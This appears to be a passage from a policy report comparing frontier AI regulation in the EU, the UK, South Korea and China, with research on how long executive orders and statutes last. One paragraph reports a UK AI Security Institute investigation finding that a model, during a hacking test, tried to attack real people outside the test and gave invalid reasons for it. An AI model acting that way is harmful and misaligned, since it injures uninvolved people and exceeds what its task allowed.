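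Parliament voted on its amendments on March 26, 2026. Negotiators failed to reach an expected deal in April because they disagreed about products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety laws, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. They agreed on May 7. Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

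| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, exam scoring and credit decisions | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
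| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late delivery of technical standards that companies needed and to many national authorities not being ready. That is a fair description, but the EU institutions and member states were responsible for much of the preparation. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 bore costs that those that waited could put off.

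The Omnibus weakened parts of the Act, but it also added the new ban and expanded the AI Office's role. The Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a model from the same company group, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission can adopt a separate implementing act on procedure for these systems, covering time limits and access to files, but is not known to have done so yet. The Omnibus softened the duty to train staff in AI. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level.

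Some future cuts to the Act's duties will not need another statute. By August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit high-risk duties where another EU product law gives equal protection. Parliament and the Council can block those acts.

The Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models. One likely reason is that the argument about missing standards was much weaker for these articles. They had already applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and most large developers had signed the code. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026, during the negotiations, probably also made it harder to argue for weaker rules on frontier models.

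The Omnibus removed one possible instrument from the chapter. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU, after a vote by the committee of member states. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need this kind of approval. The Commission now assesses a code itself, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of national representatives. Article 56(9) still lets it set common rules by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate.

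The Omnibus is mixed evidence that statutes are durable. Parliament and the Council needed eight months to change the Act, whereas Trump revoked Biden's order in a day. They also worked from a published proposal and received opinions from data protection authorities, the European Central Bank and other bodies. But they postponed the largest group of duties in the Act less than a week before the first of them would have applied. A duty is much easier to delay before it applies, because nobody relies on it yet and companies can still save money by not preparing.

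### Disputes over the code and the Commission's discretion

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code of practice in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Kaplan had a point about some details. The Act's definition of a serious incident, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. It does not mention the theft of model weights, which signatories of the code must report within five days. The usual reply is that the code is voluntary, and that Article 55 separately requires developers to keep their models secure.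 Reporting a theft is also a sensible requirement.

It is unclear how voluntary the code is in practice. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reads the August requests as a sign that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the code or to meet "its three chapters another way". If officials judge every developer against the code, it works much like a binding rule that neither Parliament nor the member states voted on. A developer could still contest that approach in court, where judges would apply the Act, not the code.

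Other critics thought the developers had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had far less access. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that a draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They had no power to amend the text, though they could write to the Commission.

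The drafters had good reason to consult developers closely, because few other people know how to test a frontier model. They published three drafts and took comments on each. This process was more open than the White House's handling of its unpublished review framework, but less open than American notice-and-comment rulemaking requires.

Other complaints concern how the Commission uses its powers. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in October that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, for example on training compute and test results.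 Applying the threshold also depends on such declarations, because the Commission usually learns from developers how much compute they used.

In the Commission's defense, it has had these powers for only four months. It sent questions within weeks and followed up on the most serious incidents. The law requires preliminary findings and a hearing before any fine. The Commission also loses little by waiting, because each request restarts the five-year limit. Because it alone oversees general-purpose models, developers do not have to deal with 27 national regulators that might read the Act differently.

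The Commission's freedom not to act is harder to defend. The Commission is a political body that also conducts the EU's trade relations with the United States, and McNeil notes that recent EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed Trump. A company that builds products on someone else's model can file a formal complaint, and the Commission must hear the company's views before closing any proceedings that the complaint started. The scientific panel can raise an alert, but neither it nor the company can make the Commission test a model or impose a fine, and no other authority can enforce the chapter in the Commission's place. By contrast, the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are elected separately, and each can decide to sue.

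## The United Kingdom: voluntary agreements and a bill not yet introduced

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. It has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), whereas the European Commission can now order a developer to give it access for testing. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but its government had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

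### Five principles for existing regulators

The decision not to legislate dates from the Conservative government's March 2023 white paper (a statement of government policy). It set out five principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government did not want a new AI regulator, so it asked existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications, to apply the principles in their own fields. It also suggested that Parliament might later require regulators to take the principles into account, but no government has legislated for this.

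Sector regulators are better placed to deal with uses of AI than with the models themselves. The medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, but no regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that can also write contracts and find software flaws. A House of Commons committee questioned whether regulators had the capacity for the work, since Ofcom had just taken on broad new powers over online safety (Professional Security's *MPs on AI*).

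In February 2024 the government confirmed this approach. It offered regulators £10 million to build their expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. But it accepted that developers of the most capable models would probably need binding duties eventually, once officials understood the risks better.

### The institute and the Seoul commitments

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Before the summit, the government had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes. At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and announced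 that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Britain and South Korea obtained a more detailed promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

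Developers have kept these commitments unevenly. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by late 2025, and xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Publication is the easiest commitment to check. Each company sets its own limit for intolerable risk, so outsiders can seldom tell whether it has crossed that limit.

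According to a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI, Kyle said Labour would work to make the commitments mandatory. California has since made them partly mandatory through SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

### Access to models in practice

In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not given AISI voluntary access to test their newest models before release. Cooperation improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI already had access to recent leading models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

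Two months later that access broke down.

| Model | Release | Access for the British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (Anthropic) | October 2024 | Before release |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | Reportedly only after release |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Early September 2026 | None before release |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Early September 2026 | Tested in the week of release |
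| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | September 22, 2026 | Reportedly withheld at the White House's request |

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its testing. Lack of time was probably not the reason, since METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates models, had ten business days of access to assess Mythos 5.1 before release (METR, 2026). Anthropic explained that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

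On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) cites an official who explained that the developers are American and that the administration had treated every new frontier model the same way. The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The White House had reversed the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

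Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption in access at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. It was longer in practice, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 more than five weeks before the reversal. An American request with no legal force interrupted Britain's main source of evidence about frontier models.

When AISI does get access, the arrangement works well. Its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and safety institutes in other countries use its testing software. Narayan argued in Computer Weekly that working directly with developers lets them fix flaws before a model is widely used.

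AISI has also published findings that a developer would not welcome. During one of its hacking tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for such attacks and that other companies' models had similar problems. AISI depends on Anthropic's goodwill but published this anyway, although outsiders cannot know what it may have left out of other reports.

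Open models are a partial exception, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) can download and test them without permission, but only after release. AISI has estimated that recent open models perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation, and the accompanying list of bills included none on AI.

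The government later told a Commons committee that it agreed AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules and to give the institute a basis in statute, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It has not published that consultation.

In early 2025 ministers reportedly postponed the bill to align with the new Trump administration. That summer Kyle reportedly preferred a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed it by at least another year. The government has also not introduced a frontier AI bill in the parliamentary session that opened with the King's Speech of 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October the government still could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

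On September 14, 2026, after taking evidence for more than a year, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Much of the report concerns deepfakes, facial recognition and the profiling of prisoners and workers, so the committee's bill would be far wider than the one in Labour's manifesto. The committee also wants more responsibility to fall on developers, who can currently pass much of their liability to the businesses that use their models. The government had two months to reply, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

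The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has also proposed a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

In November, a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, focused on frontier models. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The government has no statutory power to obtain a model, receive incident reports or stop a release, and nobody has to verify a developer's safety claims independently. The committee also found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a developer will act when its assessment of a model differs from the government's. If AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, the developer could still release it.

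### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of MPs who chair other committees, that humans must always keep control of AI. AISI had written to him the day before about companies using AI to build their next models. It warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

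Burnham's main proposal is an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to reach while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
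- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked developers to be transparent and work with AISI. He did not announce a frontier AI bill. The government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

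The second and third aims would fill gaps that the business committee had identified 12 days earlier, but the Compact could not fill them by itself. G20 declarations are political promises, and even a treaty would not normally bind a company in Britain until Parliament passed an Act to implement it. The government would therefore still need a bill to impose duties on developers, even after an agreement in 2027.

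International agreement is also uncertain. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham proposed "a single set of global principles and standards" at the United Nations in September, a few hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. Britain itself had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026).

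### Is it worth waiting?

Ministers have delayed the bill mainly to keep the rules flexible, avoid a conflict with the United States, and attract investment.

Flexibility is a good reason not to write technical tests into an Act, but it does not justify having no Act. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a narrow bill on frontier safety that would leave thresholds, model access and reporting formats largely to an expert authority. Officials could then update these details without a new Act.

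The American argument has become weaker. Britain held back its bill partly to preserve cooperation, but it still lost early access to models in September. Good relations may have helped to restore access quickly.

The effect of a bill on investment is harder to judge. American technology companies pledged £31 billion to Britain in September 2025, and ministers do not want to risk losing that money. Yet a bill covering a handful of developers would not affect most businesses that build data centres or use AI. California is still home to most of the leading American developers despite having a frontier safety statute, although the statute's duties are light. A law that let British officials block a release might worry developers more.

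The critics' case for a statute is also weaker because, as the business committee acknowledges, most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of offering a model to British customers, but that would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. It could have covered Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models if their developers were willing to delay a British launch or defy the White House. A statute would secure incident reports and tests of models on the British market more reliably than early access to every new model.

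Supporters of a statute disagree about AISI's role. ControlAI wants to turn it into a regulator with power to enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute thinks this would damage AISI's standing as a trusted technical body, because developers may be less open with testers who can punish them. The simplest solution would be for Parliament to give another authority the power to demand access and let AISI carry out the tests.

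### What could change overnight, and how fast Parliament could act

AISI is a directorate of a government department, and no Act requires it to exist. A new minister could close it, merge it with another body or change its work by announcement, as Kyle did when he removed bias from its remit. The 2023 principles are just as easy to withdraw, though regulators would keep their statutory powers.

A government can also redirect money easily. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. The latest Budget provides £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office does not say how much is for AISI. A later government could spend less on testing without repealing any law. Developers can withdraw just as quickly, because they have no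 legal duty to give AISI access.

An Act would keep the power to demand access in place when ministers change, but it would not guarantee that AISI had enough staff to use it. Parliament could pass one within days in an emergency, as it did with the Coronavirus Act, but ordinary bills take much longer. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, was in the King's Speech of July 2024. Ministers introduced it in November 2025, and it had not become law when Burnham spoke a year later.

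A statutory instrument would be faster, but ministers would first need an Act that allowed it. Under the negative procedure, ministers normally wait 21 days after presenting an instrument to Parliament before it takes effect. Some Acts let them make urgent rules at once and seek approval afterwards. The health secretary used a 1984 public health Act to make England's first Covid lockdown rules, which took effect the same day, March 26, 2020. A frontier AI Act could include a similar power for dangerous models. But a later minister could also use instruments to loosen the rules, and Parliament would be unlikely to stop them.

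## South Korea and China: thresholds set by decree and by ministry notice

South Korea already has the kind of law that the Tony Blair Institute wants for Britain, in which an Act sets the duty and officials set the technical details. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, imposes a safety duty on developers of high-compute models and leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. China has no comprehensive AI statute. Its ministries set both the duties and the thresholds under older, more general laws.

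### South Korea's Act and decree

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024. Much of it promotes the AI industry, and other parts cover labels on AI output and "high-impact" uses such as loan decisions. Article 32 contains the frontier duty. A company that trains an AI system with an amount of compute that meets a threshold set by decree must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, who sets the details of compliance by notice.

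The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. Article 32 applies only to a system that meets this threshold, uses the most advanced technology of its time, and poses risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

Because of the condition on advanced technology, the duty stops applying to models once they are no longer near the frontier, even if the decree is unchanged. But Article 32 does not give the minister the European Commission's power to add a dangerous model trained with compute below the threshold.

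When the Act took effect, the ministry held that no model in South Korea or abroad met all three conditions. Yet Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used several times 10^26 FLOP. The ministry must have doubted such estimates or relied on the other two conditions, which are much harder for an outsider to check. Newer models have probably passed the compute threshold since then, but no official list of covered models is known as of early December 2026.

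The ministry released an outline of the decree in September 2025 and took comments on the formal draft for about 40 days, until December 22. Companies then had only a month before the duty began, so the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

Fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000. The minister must first order a company that breaks Article 32 to comply, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. A frontier developer would therefore risk more from bad publicity than from the fine.

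To change the threshold, the ministry would draft an amendment and normally take comments for another 40 days. Government lawyers would review the text, the cabinet would discuss it and the president would sign it. The process would probably take a few months. Urgent changes would probably take less time, because Korean law lets ministries shorten or skip the comment period for them. The National Assembly does not vote on decrees, but it can object that one conflicts with the Act, or amend the Act itself.

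The Korean constitution allows a decree only on matters that an Act has delegated within a defined scope. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act defines the duty and uses training compute as the measure. The president could therefore move the threshold to 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, but could not extend the duty to every company with revenue above a certain amount. It is less clear that he could add the two extra conditions, since Article 32 delegates only the compute level. Developers have no reason to object, because the conditions only exempt more of them.

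### China's rules without an AI statute

China's main rule on chatbots and similar services is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023 and took comments for a month. It issued the final text with six other government bodies in July, and the measures took effect on August 15. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate. In response to the public consultation, the regulators changed this to a requirement to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

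The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to research or internal use. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. The measures set no compute threshold, so a small public chatbot can face more scrutiny than a much larger model a company uses only internally.

The 2023 measures are a departmental rule, which ranks below statutes and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. A ministry can use such a rule to create duties only if they have a basis in higher law. The measures rely on statutes about cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which cover online services well but barely address the dangers a model poses before release.

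China's State Council put an AI bill on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. In October 2025 the national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 1, 2026. The article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical standards and strengthen the monitoring of risks. It gives ministries a firmer basis for future rules but sets no threshold and imposes no specific duty on developers. China is not known to have passed a comprehensive AI statute by early December 2026.

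### Announcement No. 48

China's first known compute threshold for AI models comes from export control. On October 16, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*).

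Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, describes the technical limits in the draft. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three tests:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capabilities among the ten best in the world

The Chinese draft covers far more models than South Korea's rules because a model has to meet only one of its conditions, whereas South Korea requires all of them. The draft's parameter test is especially broad because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the draft would still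 restrict it.

By Rong's count, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks among the world's top ten. The ranking test is the least predictable, since competitors' releases can change whether a company passes or fails it. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, and published model rankings often differ.

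The draft would also restrict task-planning AI agents that can break a job into at least 20 linked steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. Agents are improving so quickly that this test could soon cover ordinary products.

Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how it makes the model available abroad:

| Model or activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Model trained on China's "core data" | Export prohibited |
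| Model trained on "important data", or meeting any of the three tests | Export restricted |
| Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence needed |
| Installing it on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Releasing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not covered |
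| Foreign use through an API, app or website | Not covered |

An API lets a customer's software send questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers. China's Commerce Ministry explained in a statement issued with the announcement that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (商务部, 2026). In its letter to Anthropic, the US Commerce Department took the opposite approach to remote use but published no explanation that companies could check.

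DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published weights are exempt because anyone can already download them, but a new open model is not public before its first release. That release therefore needs an automatic licence, which the ministry promises to grant almost as soon as a company applies. If officials later wanted to stop a release, they could revise the catalogue to require an ordinary licence instead.

### Registration before the rules are final

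The catalogue is still a draft, but the announcement requires anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register first with the Commerce Ministry, starting the same day and lasting until the revised catalogue takes effect. Registration is required when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports already under way. The exporter must identify itself and the recipient, and state the technology's destination, purpose and expected price.

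The third trigger closely fits the case of Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. In December of that year, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Rong argues that the case helped shape the new controls. Under the registration duty, officials should learn of a similar sale before it happens.

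Registration is less burdensome than a licence because the announcement sets out no approval step or penalty for failing to register. It also lets officials see whether companies are rushing technology abroad before the restrictions begin. But the duty to register has no fixed end date, and companies must apply draft definitions that may still change.

Two developers completed the process within a week. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a commentary from an account affiliated with state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models. The two registrations are good evidence that the ministry wanted to reassure the industry, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a company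 that wanted to install an unpublished frontier model on a foreign customer's servers.

The public could comment on the draft from October 16 to November 15. As of early December 2026, no summary of the comments appears to have been published and no final catalogue is known, so the registration duty presumably still applies.

### Consultation, publication and court review

Large Chinese developers had a say well before the public did. Officials had been holding closed-door talks since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian, a state-affiliated account, that the ministries had adjusted some technical limits since an earlier draft and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. They still wanted clearer compliance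 instructions. Yuyuan Tantian has a reason to stress how well officials listened, but the long list of exemptions supports the lawyers' account.

| | South Korea's decree | China's draft catalogue and registration |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Article 32 of the AI Basic Act defines the duty and asks for a compute threshold | Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law give ministries general powers over technology exports |
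| Consultation | About 40 days of public comment before the duty began | Private talks, then a month of public comment with registration already in force |
| Publication | Draft and final decree | Draft catalogue, registration form and the ministry's explanation |
| Who can change the numbers | The cabinet and the president | The Commerce and Science ministries |
| Court review | Courts can refuse to apply an unlawful decree | Companies can sue over a decision against them, but not directly over a general rule |

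If the minister ordered a Korean developer to comply with Article 32, the developer could challenge the order and argue in the same case that the decree went beyond the Act. It could also bring a constitutional complaint if the decree itself directly infringed its rights.

A Chinese developer that was refused an export licence could ask for an administrative review or sue. In such a case, the court can examine some lower-ranking ministry documents and decline to rely on them, but it cannot annul them. Chinese courts do not hear cases over acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. The ministry has justified the controls partly on national security grounds, so a court would be unlikely to question a technical limit such as 2 trillion parameters.

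Both governments can update a threshold without new legislation, but South Korea's ministers have much less freedom. The National Assembly decided what developers must do and told the president which quantity to set. China's Foreign Trade Law leaves the choice of technologies to the ministries, so they could pick compute, parameters and rankings. That makes China's catalogue easier to adapt. The ministry has promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, and it could do so by another announcement.

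The ministry also says the revision does not target any country, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as part of China's competition with Washington. Safety and competition could require different thresholds. Some of the listed technologies, such as AI that generates and mutates malicious code, are dangerous no matter who uses them. A test of whether a model ranks among the world's ten best also protects a commercial lead, and it would keep applying to China's leading developers even if their models became much safer.

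## How long orders, rules and statutes last: evidence from other fields

The oldest binding duties on AI developers date from 2023, so they are too new to be evidence of how a law or an order holds up over decades. Researchers have measured this in other fields, mostly with American data. They found, among other things, that most executive orders are still formally in force, which is surprising given that Biden's AI order was revoked.

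### Executive orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) examines executive orders issued and revoked between 1937 and 2013. It uses survival analysis, which estimates the chance that a president will revoke an order in a given year if it has lasted until then. Thrower expected orders signed under divided government to last longer, because a president who faces a hostile Congress has reason to moderate them. She also expected presidents to revoke more orders from predecessors they disagreed with.

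In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in Thrower's data and extended it to 2021. Presidents had revoked roughly 1,600 of about 6,500 orders, or a quarter. Disagreement between the old and new presidents was the most reliable predictor of revocation. The evidence on divided government was much weaker, because the estimated effect of divided government could be positive, negative or close to zero depending on which other factors the model included. In their own model, an order has about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next presidential term. The chance is about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president belongs to the other party.

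They also found that presidents revoked 21% of orders with effects that are hard to undo, such as selling land or moving a facility, but 30% of the rest. In 2015, for instance, Obama recalled some military equipment from local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then some of the armoured vehicles had become practice targets at a National Guard site in Michigan. A duty to send reports is much easier to undo than a recall like this.

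Formal revocation is an imperfect measure of how long an order lasts. One order Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 others that the White House called "obsolete or inactive", and these made up about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Counting amendments as well makes orders look less stable. *Between Two Fires*, a later study, found that presidents had altered half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31% and amended 21%, though fewer than 1% of the amendments essentially rewrote an order.

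These long-run averages probably understate the risk today, because new presidents now revoke far more orders than they used to.

| New president | Earlier orders revoked in the first 100 days | Rules cancelled under the Congressional Review Act |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 5 | 1 |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 9 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 13 | 16 during the term |
| Joe Biden, 2021 | 67 | 3 |
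| Donald Trump, 2025 | 111 by April 16 | 22 in 2025 |

The first four counts of orders come from Woolley and Peters's *Biden in Action* (2021), and the last comes from The American Presidency Project's *Donald Trump-II* (2025). The 2025 count includes revocations that Trump made by memorandum and proclamation, so the counts are not perfectly comparable. They also leave out revocations made after the first 100 days. *Between Two Fires* reports that Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, but he revoked five orders in his first 100 days. Even so, differences in counting cannot explain a rise from five to 111.

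Presidents also revoke orders in batches, so a new president can end an order without caring much about it in particular. On January 20, 2021, Biden used one order to revoke nine earlier orders, three memoranda and a pipeline permit. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked 78 actions, including Biden's AI order, which had lasted 448 days. He revoked 19 more that March, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

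### Statutes

Congress amends statutes far more often than it repeals them. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines why some major US laws keep their original form while Congress soon strengthens or weakens others. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a law's stability depends partly on political conditions when it passes, including divided government and disagreement between the House and the Senate. Divisive laws are easier for a later majority to reopen, and complex laws need more correction because their effects are hard to predict. AI statutes are complex, and New York replaced most of its RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it.

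Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the survival of all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. They found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, and even higher rates when control of Congress changed parties. Many programmes ended in the first year of the Reagan administration.

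A spending programme is in one respect easier to end than a duty on private companies, because Congress can stop funding it. A duty to publish a safety framework stays in force without an annual budget, although the officials who enforce it need one. But many spending programmes have recipients who will fight to keep them. The benefits of AI safety duties are spread across the public, while the few companies that bear the cost are well organised.

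A statute can also survive after losing its main provisions. Scheffler (2024) describes how Congress and the courts repealed or scaled back several of the most consequential provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, some before they took effect. Congress repeatedly delayed a tax on expensive employer health plans, then repealed it in 2019. Scheffler attributes such losses partly to trade-offs between enacting a law and making it last. A long delay before a duty begins can win votes for a bill, but it also gives opponents time to remove the duty. The EU's Digital Omnibus similarly postponed rules on high-risk AI days before they were due to apply.

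### How long a rule takes

Many legal scholars believe that American rulemaking "ossified" in the 1970s, meaning that courts, presidents and Congress added so many checks that agencies regulate too slowly or give up. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examines this claim using 2,792 proposed rules and 2,718 final rules from the Interior Department between 1950 and 1990, comparing the years before and after the mid-1970s.

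The department's average annual output of rules rose by more than 50% in the later period, whereas the theory predicted a fall. The authors concluded that agencies could still finish rules relatively quickly. Their earlier study of rules across the government from 1983 to 2006 found that extra procedural requirements did not significantly lengthen the process.

Agencies do not seem to have switched to guidance either. Yackee and Yackee cite a study by Connor Raso, which found that five agencies issued an average of only eight significant guidance documents for every 100 binding rules from 1996 to 2006.

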